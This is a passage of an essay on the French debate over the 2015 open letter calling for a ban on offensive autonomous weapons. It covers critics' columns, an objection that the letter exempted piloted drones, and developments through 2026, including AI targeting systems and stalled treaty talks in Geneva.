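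He thought a ban on software available to anyone would be "both complicated and delusional". He also saw no gap in the law, because the officer who activated the weapon would be responsible for what it did. But he wanted an absolute ban on using self-learning systems to detect, acquire or distinguish targets. This brings him closer to the signatories than the title of his article suggests. They wanted to ban only offensive autonomous weapons, which would still allow Phalanx, and by 2015 machine learning was the leading method of image recognition, so his ban would rule out much of the technology that worried them. His main disagreement with them was that he would let a commander use autonomous weapons to attack during intense combat.

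Several other columns from that summer survive only as headlines. In Le Figaro on 31 July, the philosopher Robert Redeker wrote about "les robots tueurs, l'utopie de Google et la déshumanisation de l'Homme" (killer robots, Google's utopia and the dehumanisation of man). Idriss Aberkane's column in Le Point on 6 August was called "Les dangers de la guerre artificielle" (the dangers of artificial war). In its headline, Atlantico promised to explain what Hawking, Musk and others had overlooked about AI's potential benefits.

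### The weapons the letter left out

An anonymous robotics researcher argued on 5 August, writing for Tendance CLAIRE, a current of the New Anticapitalist Party, that the letter did not go far enough. The researcher wrote that human-piloted drones were the most widely used robotic weapons, chiefly by the United States and its allies, and cited studies by Stanford and New York University, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International on the civilians they killed and the fear they spread. The letter explicitly exempted these drones. According to the researcher, some of its initiators did not consider them harmful in themselves, while others had left them out for tactical reasons, hoping to attract more signatures and avoid antagonising Western governments and media. Either way, the researcher warned, people might end up fighting a "virtual" battle against weapons that did not yet exist.

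The signatories never explained the exemption, but they had a reasonable case for it. Piloted drones cannot proliferate as cheaply as autonomous ones, and governments find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet own, as they did with blinding lasers. The researcher still considered the letter crucial. No earlier initiative had won over so many researchers, many of whom had never signed a petition before, and activists could now talk to them about the drones already in use.

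Léonard Van Rompaey, a specialist in the law of these weapons, told Le Monde in December that the debate on robots was overshadowing immediate threats such as cyber weapons and drones (Pflimlin, 2015). He also thought a legal ban was very unlikely for the time being.

### The dispute since 2015

On feasibility, the signatories have proved more accurate than their critics. *Robots létaux autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2012) reported that the French army planned to use autonomous robots by about 2035. But in March 2026 the Belgian philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre told Le Monde that armies such as the American and Israeli ones were already capable of making autonomous weapons (Legros, 2026, *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*). Her interview also supports one of Ganascia's complaints, since she found it difficult to say whether the systems then in use were autonomous because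 states had still not agreed on a legal definition.

The anonymous researcher's criticism also remains valid. Ruffo de Calabre was most concerned about AI systems that pick out targets so quickly that the people in charge have little time to tell civilians from soldiers. Her example was the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Such a system probably falls outside the July letter's definition if a person approves each strike, however hurriedly. She argued that people must be able to check the data beforehand, not just veto a strike at the last minute. Like de Boisboissel, she held that responsibility always lies with humans, but she extended it beyond the commander to the company that designed the software and the politicians who chose to adopt it.

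French governments were cautious. In November 2018 campaigners complained on Human Rights Watch's website that the armed forces ministry was developing weapons under less and less human control despite promising not to let killer robots emerge. They cited a programme by the manufacturers Dassault and Thales to give machines "more autonomy and artificial intelligence". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) urged France to oppose the weapons outright.

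Six years later, in October 2024, Human Rights Watch published an appeal to France by its French director and the heads of Amnesty International France and the Observatoire des armements, which monitors the arms trade. They credited France with a significant part in starting the talks in Geneva, but wrote that a minority of states, including Russia and India, were now blocking them, since a single country could prevent agreement there. They asked France to fully support talks on a treaty at the UN General Assembly instead. To show the urgency, they cited Israel's "Gospel" and "Lavender" targeting systems in Gaza, loitering munitions in Ukraine and Libya, and armed drones with laser-guided bombs in Ethiopia. These examples make it harder to argue that states are not racing ahead, although not all of them are autonomous in the July letter's sense. No statement of France's position from 2026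 has been found.

According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, states have continued to meet in Geneva in a group of governmental experts. Campaigners described the talks as deadlocked in 2024. While it lasted, the deadlock kept governments there from adopting either proposal from the French dispute, the signatories' ban or new international rules of use like those Jeangène Vilmer had recommended.
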